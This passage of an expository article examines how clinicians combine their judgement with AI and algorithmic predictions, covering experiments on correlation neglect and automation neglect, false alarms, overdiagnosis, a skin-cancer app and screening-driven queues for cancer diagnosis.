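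The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or had to return after being sent home. If every error counts equally, the physicians were right 55% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule that admitted only patients scoring above 7. But that rule missed 27% of the patients who needed admission, whereas the physicians missed about 1%. When the cut-off was low enough to match the physicians' sensitivity, the score's specificity was 19%, slightly below their 24%. The score's large lead in accuracy therefore depends on the value judgement that an unnecessary admission is as bad as a missed haemorrhage.

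Alur and colleagues tested whether physicians had information beyond the nine facts by comparing pairs of patients who matched on all nine. In 44 of 1,000 matched pairs, the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. No algorithm that uses only the nine facts can tell such patients apart, and physicians with no further information would choose the right one half the time. The physicians chose correctly in 42 of the 44 pairs.

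The test can't show what the physicians had noticed. One possibility is that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include blood thinners, and the patient's record may not list them, but a physician can ask the patient about them.

Only admitted patients could receive urgent treatment in hospital, and that treatment counted as evidence that they had needed admission. Alur and colleagues think this did little to distort the results, because a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment and the data included patients who came back after discharge.

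The physicians' extra information may have improved predictions only slightly on average. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted the same patients into seven groups within which simple algorithms could barely tell patients' risks apart. The physicians' decisions still carried information within these groups, but adding them to the algorithm's prediction lowered its average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

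The physicians contributed most in one of the groups. A rule that left only that group to them would have decided 86% of cases automatically. Under it, 54% of the patients who could safely go home would have been admitted, down from 77%. But it would also have missed 2.6% of the patients who needed admission, more than the 1% that guidelines allow.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, similarly analysed 500 chest X-rays. They compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms predicted atelectasis on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), and among these the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients without the condition. On these X-rays, they also beat every algorithm on a measure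 of correlation that gives no credit for answering the same way every time.

The radiologists also missed some patients with a collapsed lung. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right 106 times. Two of the radiologists were right 107 times and the third 97 times. One of the two who were right 107 times correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 who had the condition. Whether that improves on the algorithms depends on how harmful a missed collapsed lung is compared with a false alarm.

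These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from reading the same image differently, which a better algorithm might learn to do. The reference standard was also the majority vote of five other radiologists, which would favour the three if radiologists tend to make the same mistakes. The emergency physicians' advantage is harder for a better algorithm to remove, because it came from something not in the data.

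### What carries over to current AI

In Meehl's day, a formula could use only facts that someone had coded for it. According to Recht, Meehl noted in 1986 that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. Current models can read clinical notes, scans and transcripts of conversations. If a nurse mentions a broken leg in a note, a language model can take it into account, which a formula from 1954 could not. Models still cannot use facts that nobody recorded, such as a medicine the patient forgot to mention or a smell of alcohol on the breath.

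The argument about averages still applies to any model fitted to the outcomes of enough similar patients. Equal weights are less useful than they were, because developers often have far more data. The eight X-ray algorithms, for example, were trained on 224,316 images. A clinic with a few dozen past cases could still do well with an equally weighted sum.

The argument is weaker for language models. They learn largely from text, much of it written by doctors, so they may not weigh evidence by how well it predicts what happens to patients. They may also be inconsistent, like the models that changed their advice when a patient insisted. The old comparisons also covered questions with a few fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about who is better at working up a whole case, which language models now attempt.

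In Dawes's division of labour, people choose and code the facts and a formula adds them up. This also applies less well now that an image classifier can find the relevant features itself. A doctor may now contribute most by noticing an unrecorded fact and entering it, so that the model can weigh it with the rest.

Overriding a model's answer becomes harder to justify as the model improves. If a model is right 80% of the time, its odds of being wrong are 1 to 4, and a fact must have a likelihood ratio above 4 to justify reversing the answer, but if the model is right 95% of the time, the odds are 1 to 19 and the ratio must be above 19.

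## Redundant signals and how clinicians weigh them

Before adjusting a model's answer for a fact, a doctor has to know whether the model has already used it. If a nurse's note about a broken leg was among the model's inputs, its answer already reflects the injury, and a doctor who adjusts for it again counts it twice. A doctor can make the same mistake when an AI bases its answer on a scan that the doctor has also read.

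### What a signal is worth

A particular test result can mislead an ideal reasoner, but free information never makes the reasoner's decisions worse on average across many patients, because the reasoner can always ignore it.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the average improvement in decisions when someone makes the best possible use of it. Let H be what the clinician already knows and A the AI's signal. The marginal value of the AI's signal is what it adds to the clinician's own knowledge:

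v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

The man with the nodule had a 10% pre-test probability of cancer and a 60% threshold for surgery, based on a harm of 3 and a benefit of 2. Suppose a radiologist and an AI, each with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, both read the scans of 1,000 men like him, and no other test is available. As before, one positive reading raises the probability only to 47%, so neither reading alone would change any decision, and v(H) and v(A) are both zero.

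Together the readings may be worth a lot or nothing:

- If the radiologist and the AI make their errors independently, they both flag 64 of the 100 men with cancer and 9 of the 900 without. Each of these 73 men has an 88% probability of cancer, so surgery is right for them. It brings a net benefit of 64 × 2 − 9 × 3 = 101, and v(A|H) is 101.
- If the AI merely repeats the radiologist's reading, they flag the same 170 men, of whom 80 have cancer. The probability stays at 47%, nobody should have surgery, and v(A|H) is zero.

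Now suppose the AI does repeat the radiologist's reading, but the doctor treats it as independent confirmation. The doctor multiplies the odds by 8 a second time, arrives at 88% and sends all 170 men for surgery. The result is 80 × 2 − 90 × 3 = −110. Without the AI, the doctor would have operated on nobody and done no harm.

Most real pairs of signals fall between these extremes. The AI might confirm 90% of the radiologist's correct flags and 60% of the false ones, because both often misread the same harmless shadows. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 instead of 8 and raises the probability from 47% to only 57%, still short of the threshold. The AI's published sensitivity and specificity could be the same in all three cases. To weigh its flag correctly, the doctor needs to know how the AI performs on patients the radiologist has already flagged, but manufacturers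 rarely have a reason to measure that.

Amin and colleagues give a similar example with a rare disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent flags mean 83.1%. An AI that looks useless alone can therefore be very useful to a doctor who has different evidence. If the doctor has already seen the same evidence, even a highly accurate AI may add almost nothing.

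### What happens as the AI improves

Information overlap is the share of the AI's information that the clinician already has. Correlation neglect means treating two signals as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues built a model to determine when correlation neglect makes information overlap harmful.

They imagine the evidence about a patient as a large pool of small, equally informative cues. The clinician has some of them and so does the AI. If the AI has 60 cues and the clinician already knows 40 of those, the overlap λ is 2/3. The task is to estimate a number, such as how far a disease has progressed, and the loss is the square of the error. The gain from giving the clinician the AI is then

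gain = v(A|H) − penalty for misusing the AI

so assistance does harm whenever the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

Let *t*₀ be the precision of what anyone would know before seeing the patient, and *t*H and *t*A the precision of the clinician's and the AI's evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it grows with the number of cues. The expected losses are

- clinician alone: 1 / (*t*₀ + *t*H)
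- AI alone: 1 / (*t*₀ + *t*A)
- clinician with AI, ignoring the overlap: 1/T + 2λ*t*A / T², where T = *t*₀ + *t*H + *t*A

In the last line, 1/T is the loss the clinician would have if the two sets of evidence were separate, and the rest is the additional loss due to their overlap.

When the overlap is 2/3 and *t*₀ and *t*H are both 1, the clinician alone has a loss of 0.500. A weak AI (*t*A = 0.5) raises the clinician's loss to 0.507, although an ideal reasoner with the same AI would reduce it to 0.483. An AI as good as the clinician (*t*A = 1) lowers the loss to 0.481, which is better than either alone. With a stronger AI (*t*A = 1.5), the clinician's loss falls to 0.449, but the AI alone would have a loss of 0.400.

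The order of these stages depends on the overlap. The table gives the best arrangement for one example of each pattern, again with *t*₀ and *t*H equal to 1.

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Clinician with AI | Clinician with AI, until *t*A is about 1.55 | AI alone |
| Middle (0.67) | Clinician alone, until *t*A is about 0.67 | Clinician with AI, until *t*A is about 1.11 | AI alone |
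| High (0.85) | Clinician alone | Clinician alone, until *t*A is 1 | AI alone |

The boundary between low and middle overlap is always 1/2, because below that most of the AI's evidence is new to the clinician. The boundary between middle and high overlap is 3/4 here and rises if the clinician is more expert. When the overlap is high, the clinician and the AI should never work on the same case.

In every row the AI alone eventually does best. Amin and colleagues call automation unavoidable under these conditions, which assume that the AI gets better while clinicians keep using it exactly as badly as before. But a clinician who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI than the AI does alone, however good it became.

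They also assume that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. This is reasonable if each new version takes more cues from the same pool, but less reasonable if an image classifier is replaced by a model that also reads the patient's notes. In that case, the overlap rises if the doctor has read those notes and falls otherwise.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians' use of AI changes with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first but only 12% by the second year, and patients' mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when to believe the AI, or they may have stopped checking its results, which would also lower the rejection rate.

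### Radiologists reading X-rays with an AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on how doctors combine their own evidence with an AI's. Agarwal's team, which is separate from the Agrawal team that modelled judgement, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals.

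The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It was contextual information, meaning information about a case that the clinician has and the AI does not. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to show how probable they thought it was, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

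The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks before they saw a patient again.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The second and third designs show how the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when the AI's prediction is available.

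The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gives a probability for each of 14 common findings. It cannot use the patient's history, and a newer model would probably score better, so the experiment is better evidence of how radiologists treat an AI's predictions than of how good those predictions can be. The radiologists read about CheXpert's accuracy, studied 50 example cases with its output and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

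Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital set the reference standard by reading every case with its history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (an abnormal white area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, which means it gave a patient with the finding a higher score than a patient without it 85% of the time. The best combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have raised this to 0.88.

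When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, their estimates moved towards it, and the average gap between the two shrank by 18.3%. But their estimates were on average no closer to the reference standard than before. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4.0%. Part of that improvement may come from the study's design, because the experts who set the standard had also read the history.

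The average effect was flat because gains and losses offset each other. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a finding a very low probability and did harm when they gave it an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident, and usually right, that the patient didn't have the finding. No class of predictions would harm an ideal reasoner on average, so the radiologists must have been misusing some of them.

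### Two errors at once

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists arrived at their final opinions, using the formula

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the prediction's likelihood ratio for someone who has already seen the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues compared a model based on this ratio with one in which radiologists use the prediction's likelihood ratio on its own, as if they hadn't seen the X-ray. The second model fitted the data far better, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88.

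The radiologists therefore made two errors. They showed correlation neglect, and they also showed automation neglect, which means giving AI output less weight than its accuracy warrants. (The opposite error is automation bias.)

Automation neglect alone could not have caused the harm. Someone who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any change the AI makes to their decision is an improvement. Correlation neglect can move someone in the wrong direction.

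Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts this patient's probability at 60%. The AI's prediction is 30%. For someone who knew only the 10% base rate, this would be evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence raises the estimate from 60% to 85%, or to 67% with the estimated weights. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's, which is a reason to lower the estimate.

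The radiologists' averages showed this pattern: when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction would justify moving the estimate in one direction if considered alone, but in the opposite direction once the radiologist's own evidence was taken into account. Seeing the prediction made those readings worse and another 25.1% much better. It made the remaining 52.4% slightly worse, because the direction was right but a radiologist could easily adjust too far.

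We can also apply the estimated weights to the man with the nodule. The radiologist flagged his scan, which put his probability of cancer at 47%, and now the AI has flagged it too.

| What the AI's flag adds | Correct probability | Doctor who treats it as fully independent | Doctor with the radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely new evidence | 88% | 88% | 61% |
| Partly the same evidence, as in the earlier example | 57% | 88% | 61% |
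| Nothing new | 47% | 88% | 61% |

The doctor in the last column reacts too little when the AI's prediction adds new information and too much when it doesn't. At a threshold of 60%, the man has surgery in every row, although he shouldn't in two of them.

The table also suggests that correcting automation neglect alone could be a mistake. Persuading this doctor to trust the AI fully would change every 61% to 88%, which is better in the first row but much worse in the other two. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by building on the model of Amin and colleagues. In this version, people who ignore the overlap also give the AI's evidence a weight β, and a more capable AI can make them less accurate once the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. That threshold is 50% with full trust (β = 1) and 86% with β = 0.285.

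The estimate of 0.285 comes from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, so it may not apply to doctors. Those people were still 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI. Low trust also has a drawback in the model, because it lowers the level of ability at which the AI would do better alone.

Individual radiologists differed widely, and 48% of them did better with the AI on the two main findings. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists on all 15 assessments for which the AI gave a prediction, and counted how often their probability estimates were on the correct side of 50%. Their accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained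 more. A typical difference between radiologists in either respect corresponded to a difference in gain of only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The pattern fits the idea that using advice well depends on knowing how often one is wrong without it.

### Who should decide each X-ray

If AI assistance sometimes does harm, a hospital might do better to show the AI's prediction to radiologists only in some cases. For each level of the AI's prediction of airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether it would be best for the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI to decide. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10, about what they had paid, and the AI's at nothing. They treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding because the radiologists had behaved as if it were. The dollar cost of a missed finding is a value judgement, so they tried a wide range of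 values.

If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that the finding was absent, its prediction improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI alone was better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without its prediction, so a radiologist with the AI was the best choice in few cases. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the prediction.

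The most accurate of these arrangements would lead to fewer errors than giving every case to an unassisted radiologist, and would save $4.90 of radiologists' time per case. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that each case should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

This result depends on how the radiologists used the predictions. If they had combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist with the AI would have been the best choice for most cases once a missed finding cost enough. Even at $10,000 per missed finding, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would never have changed its answer. A hospital that could train its radiologists to allow for overlap would therefore want a very different arrangement from one that couldn't. The experiment doesn't show whether such training works, since the radiologists never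 learned which of their readings had been right.

The reference standard is a weakness here too, because the five experts may share some of the participants' mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the main analysis with several other standards, including one that kept only cases on which the experts were clear, and found similar results, but every alternative relied on radiologists' opinions. The calculation also treats one finding at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several. If a hospital let the AI decide about the lungs while a radiologist decided about the heart, it would almost certainly save less time than the figures suggest.

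### The same result with a different label

The radiologists underweighted the AI, but the experiment included no other source of advice, so it doesn't show whether they would have treated a colleague's opinion the same way. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested whether the AI label itself makes a difference.

In one study, 372 Danish primary care physicians, from 21.5% of the country's clinics, received descriptions of fictional women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics help if bacteria are causing the symptoms, but a laboratory culture takes two to four days to show whether they are. In the meantime, doctors often use a dipstick, a strip that changes colour when urine contains signs of infection.

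Each physician estimated the probability of infection in six patients, saw a positive or negative result and then gave a new estimate. The result came from a dipstick for 193 physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool for the other 179. According to the instructions, the tool used the patient's medical records and the dipstick result to predict the culture result. In both groups the stated sensitivity was 80% and specificity 60%, so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 2 and a negative result a ratio of 1/3.

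After a dipstick result, the physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. After an AI result with the same stated accuracy, the change was 7.6 points (41%) smaller. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly used the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians changed their estimate by less than three points for most of their patients, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

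These non-adopters were not obviously worse doctors. Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national records and found that the clinics of non-adopters and adopters had similar antibiotic prescribing and similar rates of avoidable hospital admissions. Non-adopters' clinics used email and video consultations less and the telephone more. When asked what they had considered, non-adopters more often mentioned distrusting the tool or not knowing how it worked, while adopters more often mentioned that it used more data than they had. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark.

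Some of the discount could be justified. The AI had supposedly used the patient's records, and the physicians had just read a short summary of her conditions and medicines, so the AI's result may have overlapped with what they knew. But the summary was only a few lines long, so overlap is unlikely to explain a 41% reduction. A better defence is that the experiment's correct answer assumes the stated accuracy is true, and it is sensible for a doctor to doubt the advertised accuracy of a new product that nobody in the clinic has used. However, Huang and colleagues point out that the physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results at least as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick.

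Clinicians responded differently to its negative results. A negative result should change the estimated odds of infection more than a positive one, because a likelihood ratio of 1/3 divides the odds by 3, while a ratio of 2 only doubles them. The table shows what the responses that Huang and colleagues estimated would mean for a patient whose probability of infection starts at 50%.

| Result | Correct | Dipstick | AI tool |
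|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians were close to the correct answer in both directions with the dipstick, but with the AI they moved 15 points up or down, as if both results were equally informative. This remained true when Huang and colleagues left out the non-adopters. They attribute the difference to medical training, which teaches that a negative result on this dipstick is good at ruling out an infection but has no such rule for a new AI tool. Stating the sensitivity and specificity was evidently not enough to replace such a rule.

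The difference affected treatment. When physicians had initially planned to prescribe antibiotics, they decided against it after 40% of negative dipsticks but only about 25% of negative AI results. Overall, patients with a negative result were prescribed antibiotics 14% of the time in the dipstick group and about 18% of the time in the AI group, although this gap could be due to chance. After a positive result, there was no clear difference in prescribing. Because the patients were invented, nobody can say which of the extra prescriptions were mistakes. But if the stated accuracy is right, a negative AI result was just as good a reason to withhold antibiotics as a negative dipstick.

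### A redundant dipstick

Huang and colleagues then gave the same physicians three more patients with mild symptoms and showed them an AI result and a dipstick result together. The two always agreed. About half of the physicians saw a message on every screen saying that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. The others learned that it hadn't, so for them the dipstick was separate evidence.

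The first group should have reacted less. Huang and colleagues calculated that correct reasoning would have made its average change 7.3 percentage points smaller. The actual difference was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same whether or not the analysis included physicians who had ignored the AI earlier, or those who thought they could read a dipstick better than the AI.

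In the first part, some physicians had seen an AI result for an equally mild case, without the dipstick. When that result was positive, they prescribed antibiotics for 8% of these patients. They prescribed for about 16% when they saw a positive AI result of the same accuracy alongside a positive dipstick that the AI result already included. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison rests on only 130 decisions. But this is a pure case of double counting, because the dipstick adds no information to a tool that already makes full use of it.

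### Comparing the two experiments

The experiments agree, and together they are more convincing than either would be alone because they have different weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues used a real AI and real X-rays, but they had to estimate how far the AI's evidence overlapped with the radiologists'. Their estimate assumed that the probabilities a radiologist gave for all the findings captured everything relevant that the radiologist had seen. Huang and colleagues didn't need this assumption because they told physicians whether the AI had used the dipstick, but their patients and tool were imaginary. The physicians' answers still deserve some weight, because those who prescribed more antibiotics in the survey also tended to work in clinics that prescribe more to similar patients.

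Neither experiment lasted long enough for the doctors to learn from their results. The Danish physicians spent a median of about 20 minutes on theirs, including the questionnaires. Both experiments therefore show how doctors treat an unfamiliar tool, and the falling rejection rate in Goldsmith-Pinkham's hospitals suggests that automation neglect may fade. Correlation neglect seems less likely to fade without help. A doctor who follows up patients can find out that the AI is usually right, but would need careful records to find out how often it is right when the doctor already agrees with it.

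One remedy, suggested by Amin and colleagues, is to train the AI to predict what clinicians tend to miss, so that it repeats less of what they already know. Huang and colleagues consider letting the AI combine all the signals and show the doctor only the final result, so that the doctor can't count the dipstick result twice. But more than 75% of the physicians in their study said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, even though the AI had already used it. They have good reason to want this, because a doctor who can't see what went into the AI's answer can't notice that something is missing.

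## What better-informed decisions cost

Free information never harms an ideal reasoner, but information in a hospital is rarely free, even if the software costs nothing to run. A flag on a scan leads to a conversation with the patient, often another test and sometimes an operation, and other patients may wait longer as a result.

### False alarms

Suppose an AI screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 495 of the 9,900 without it. Only 15% of the 585 flagged people are ill, so doctors investigate five or six healthy people for each case they find.

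A more sensitive AI would hardly change this. At 100% sensitivity it would find ten more cases, but the 495 false alarms would remain. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms to 99, and nearly half of the flagged people would be ill.

Software that reads a whole health record can check for many diseases at once. If each check has a specificity of 95% and errors are independent across checks, a healthy person's chance of at least one false alarm from *n* checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

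| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If 20 checks were independent, each would need a specificity of about 99.7% to keep the share of healthy people who get any false alarm to 5%. Real checks often share evidence, so their errors tend to fall on the same people. This lowers the share who get any false alarm, but if each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the average is still one per healthy person (20 × 5%), so some people get several.

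Repeating one test has a similar effect. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* cites a finding that half of women who have a yearly mammogram (a breast X-ray) for ten years get at least one false positive. A false positive rate of only about 7% per mammogram would produce this if the errors were independent from year to year.

Setting a single strict cut-off for a whole set of checks can stop false alarms from accumulating. The Galleri blood test looks for a signal that many cancers share, and a trial of it in England recruited 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77. Vennells (2026), in *First papers published in major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reports that the test gave a false alarm less than 0.5% of the time and that about half of the people with a positive result had cancer. But only around a third of the people with cancer tested positive. That works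 out to roughly 50 cancers found, 50 false alarms and 100 cancers missed for every 10,000 people tested.

The trial did not achieve its main goal of reducing the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4, the two most advanced stages. NHS-Galleri, the trial's own website, reports a fall of more than 20% in stage 4 cancers but also more stage 3 cancers among those who had the test. The fall in stage 4 may matter a great deal to patients, because doctors can treat many stage 3 cancers with the aim of curing them. But we can't tell from the stage at diagnosis whether fewer people die.

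### Cascades and overdiagnosis

A cascade is a chain of further tests and treatments set off by one result. Ganguli and colleagues measured cascades after breast screening, in a study summarised by Dusetzina, a professor of health policy. They used insurance claims from nearly 20,000 American women aged 40 to 64 who had either a mammogram or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). MRI is more sensitive than mammography but gives more false positives.

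Three-quarters of the women who had an MRI later had at least one event that could be part of a cascade, such as a laboratory test, a procedure or a new diagnosis. Compared with mammograms, MRIs were followed by 39 more breast-related events per 100 women and nearly 20 more unrelated to the breast. Spending on these events was $1,404 higher per woman. Some of this care was probably useful. Claims data also don't show why a woman had an MRI, and if women at higher risk chose MRI more often, they would have needed more follow-up anyway.

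The events unrelated to the breast happen because an image shows more than the doctor was looking for. An AI that checks every organ on a scan could have the same effect. The man with the nodule had his chest scanned because of a cough. If software also examined his thyroid and adrenal glands, he might need two more appointments without his chance of survival improving.

Some of the disease a cascade uncovers will be overdiagnosed, meaning that it is correctly detected but would never have harmed the patient, because it disappears, stops growing or grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else. Vogt, Green and colleagues stress in *How precision medicine and screening with big data could increase overdiagnosis* that this is different from a false positive. Greater specificity makes false positives rarer, but overdiagnosis becomes more common as tests become more sensitive and find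 milder abnormalities, so even a test that makes no errors can do harm.

Overdiagnosis is also hard to notice, because it makes medical care look more successful. Suppose doctors in a town diagnose seven cancers a year and three of the patients die. Screening then finds three more cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and saves nobody. The death rate among cancer patients falls from 43% (three of seven) to 30% (three of ten), although three people still die. Each of the three extra patients can reasonably believe that screening saved their life.

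Vogt and colleagues worry most about screening that measures many things about healthy people, from genes to sleep. One such project followed 108 apparently healthy people for nine months and found several abnormalities in every one. Another found abnormalities in 164 of 209 people. Screening for more diseases also flags more people. Genetic risk scores for five diseases put 20% of the population at "high risk" of at least one, and scores for enough diseases would put almost everyone in that group.

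These figures measure how much such screening finds, but not how much of it is overdiagnosis. To measure that, researchers would have to leave some abnormalities untreated and follow people for decades. Vogt and colleagues accept that better algorithms might eventually help identify harmless abnormalities and so reduce overdiagnosis.

An AI trained on pathologists' labels learns to predict what pathologists would call cancer, but not whether that cancer will kill the patient. The Lown Institute quotes the physicians Adewole Adamson and Gil Welch, who expect such an AI to be more consistent than people but not necessarily "closer to the truth". They suggest training AI to pick out the cases on which pathologists disagree, so that doctors know the diagnosis is uncertain. Other researchers propose training AI on autopsies, because many older people die with a cancer that did not kill them.

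### A skin-cancer app

In 2019 a large Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of SkinVision, a phone app that uses AI to rate a photograph of a skin spot as low or high risk. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection evaluated* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared a year of insurance claims from 18,960 people who used the app with claims from 56,880 similar people who didn't.

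Per 1,000 people, about 14 more users than non-users had a claim for skin cancer or a precancerous growth, and about 42 more had a claim for a harmless mole or other benign growth. General practitioners (GPs) cut out or sampled skin growths 75 times per 1,000 users, compared with 34 times per 1,000 non-users.

Each additional cancer or precancer cost €2,567 to find and treat, including €1,843 for benign growths. Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimate that even a perfectly accurate app would have cost €1,119 per additional case. Some of those cases would be overdiagnosis, because the app looks for both melanoma and precancerous patches that seldom become dangerous. Dermatologists who reviewed the photographs remotely changed a third of the AI's high-risk ratings to low risk, so without their review, the app might have led to more unnecessary care.

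People who install such an app may worry more about their skin. Users who received only low-risk ratings still had twice as many claims for benign growths as similar non-users (3.5% against 1.7%), which the AI's false alarms can't explain. The same research group therefore ran a randomised trial, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, which gave some of its 19,009 participants free access to the app.

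| In one year | App users | Similar non-users | Trial: offered the app | Trial: not offered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Benign growths | 5.9% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Skin care costs per person | €65 | €43 | €63 | €47 |

In the trial, the app clearly increased care for benign growths, but the difference in skin cancer could be due to chance. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* also reports no significant difference in melanoma, which doctors found in 0.26% of people with access to the app and 0.31% of those without.

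The increase in care for benign growths was about 13 per 1,000, less than a third of the earlier estimate. One reason is probably that random assignment spread worried people evenly between the groups. Another is that the trial counted everyone who was offered the app, including people who may never have used it.

The trial may still underestimate what the app can do. Compared with people who ignored the invitation, participants were nearly three times as likely to be diagnosed with a cancer or precancer. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, suspects that taking part prompted people in the control group to have worrying spots checked. That would hide some of the app's benefit and some of its cost. SkinVision helped fund the trial, which makes the unfavourable result more credible.

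### Queues for scans and specialists

AI can flag more people for follow-up faster than a hospital can train radiologists. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that AI could speed up one patient's diagnosis while delaying everyone else's. People with a suspicious result still need scans, specialists and biopsies, and they join the same queue as patients whose doctors suspected cancer without AI. In the UK, more than 90% of people referred for suspected cancer turn out not to have it.

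Delays grow faster than referrals when a service is nearly full. Suppose a clinic can do ten biopsies a week on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where patients arrive at random and each takes a random amount of time, the average time from referral to completed biopsy is

1 / (capacity − referrals) weeks

If a clinic can see ten patients a week, the average wait is one week with nine referrals a week, two weeks with 9.5, and five weeks with 9.8. Going from nine referrals to 9.5, an increase of less than 6%, doubles the average wait for all patients, including those who never used an AI. If referrals stay above ten a week, the queue grows until the clinic adds capacity or doctors refer fewer people.

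Ranji's evidence comes from the regions that hosted the Galleri trial. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.9 million referrals for suspected cancer of the lung, head and neck, or upper digestive tract. It measures the share of patients who waited more than 28 days to learn whether they had cancer.

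In the eight participating regions, this share rose from 28.6% before the trial to 29.6% in its first six months. In the other 13 regions, it fell from 28.9% to 26.3%. After adjusting for other differences, Mann and colleagues estimate that participation increased delays by 3.4 percentage points in the first six months and by 4.8 in the next six. They detected no effect after that. Referrals also rose faster in the participating regions at first.

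This fits Ranji's argument, although the regions were not randomly assigned. The blood test may also not account for the whole increase. Even if all 142,000 volunteers had taken it, one positive per 100 people would mean about 1,400 positives per round of testing, which is few compared with 1.9 million referrals. A small increase can cause a noticeable delay when a queue is near its limit, but the participating regions may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

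The threshold for operating on the man with the nodule and the decision to send him for a biopsy both depend on what he could gain or lose. A doctor's usual reasoning doesn't account for the extra days that his biopsy adds to another patient's wait.

### Alerts and clinicians' attention

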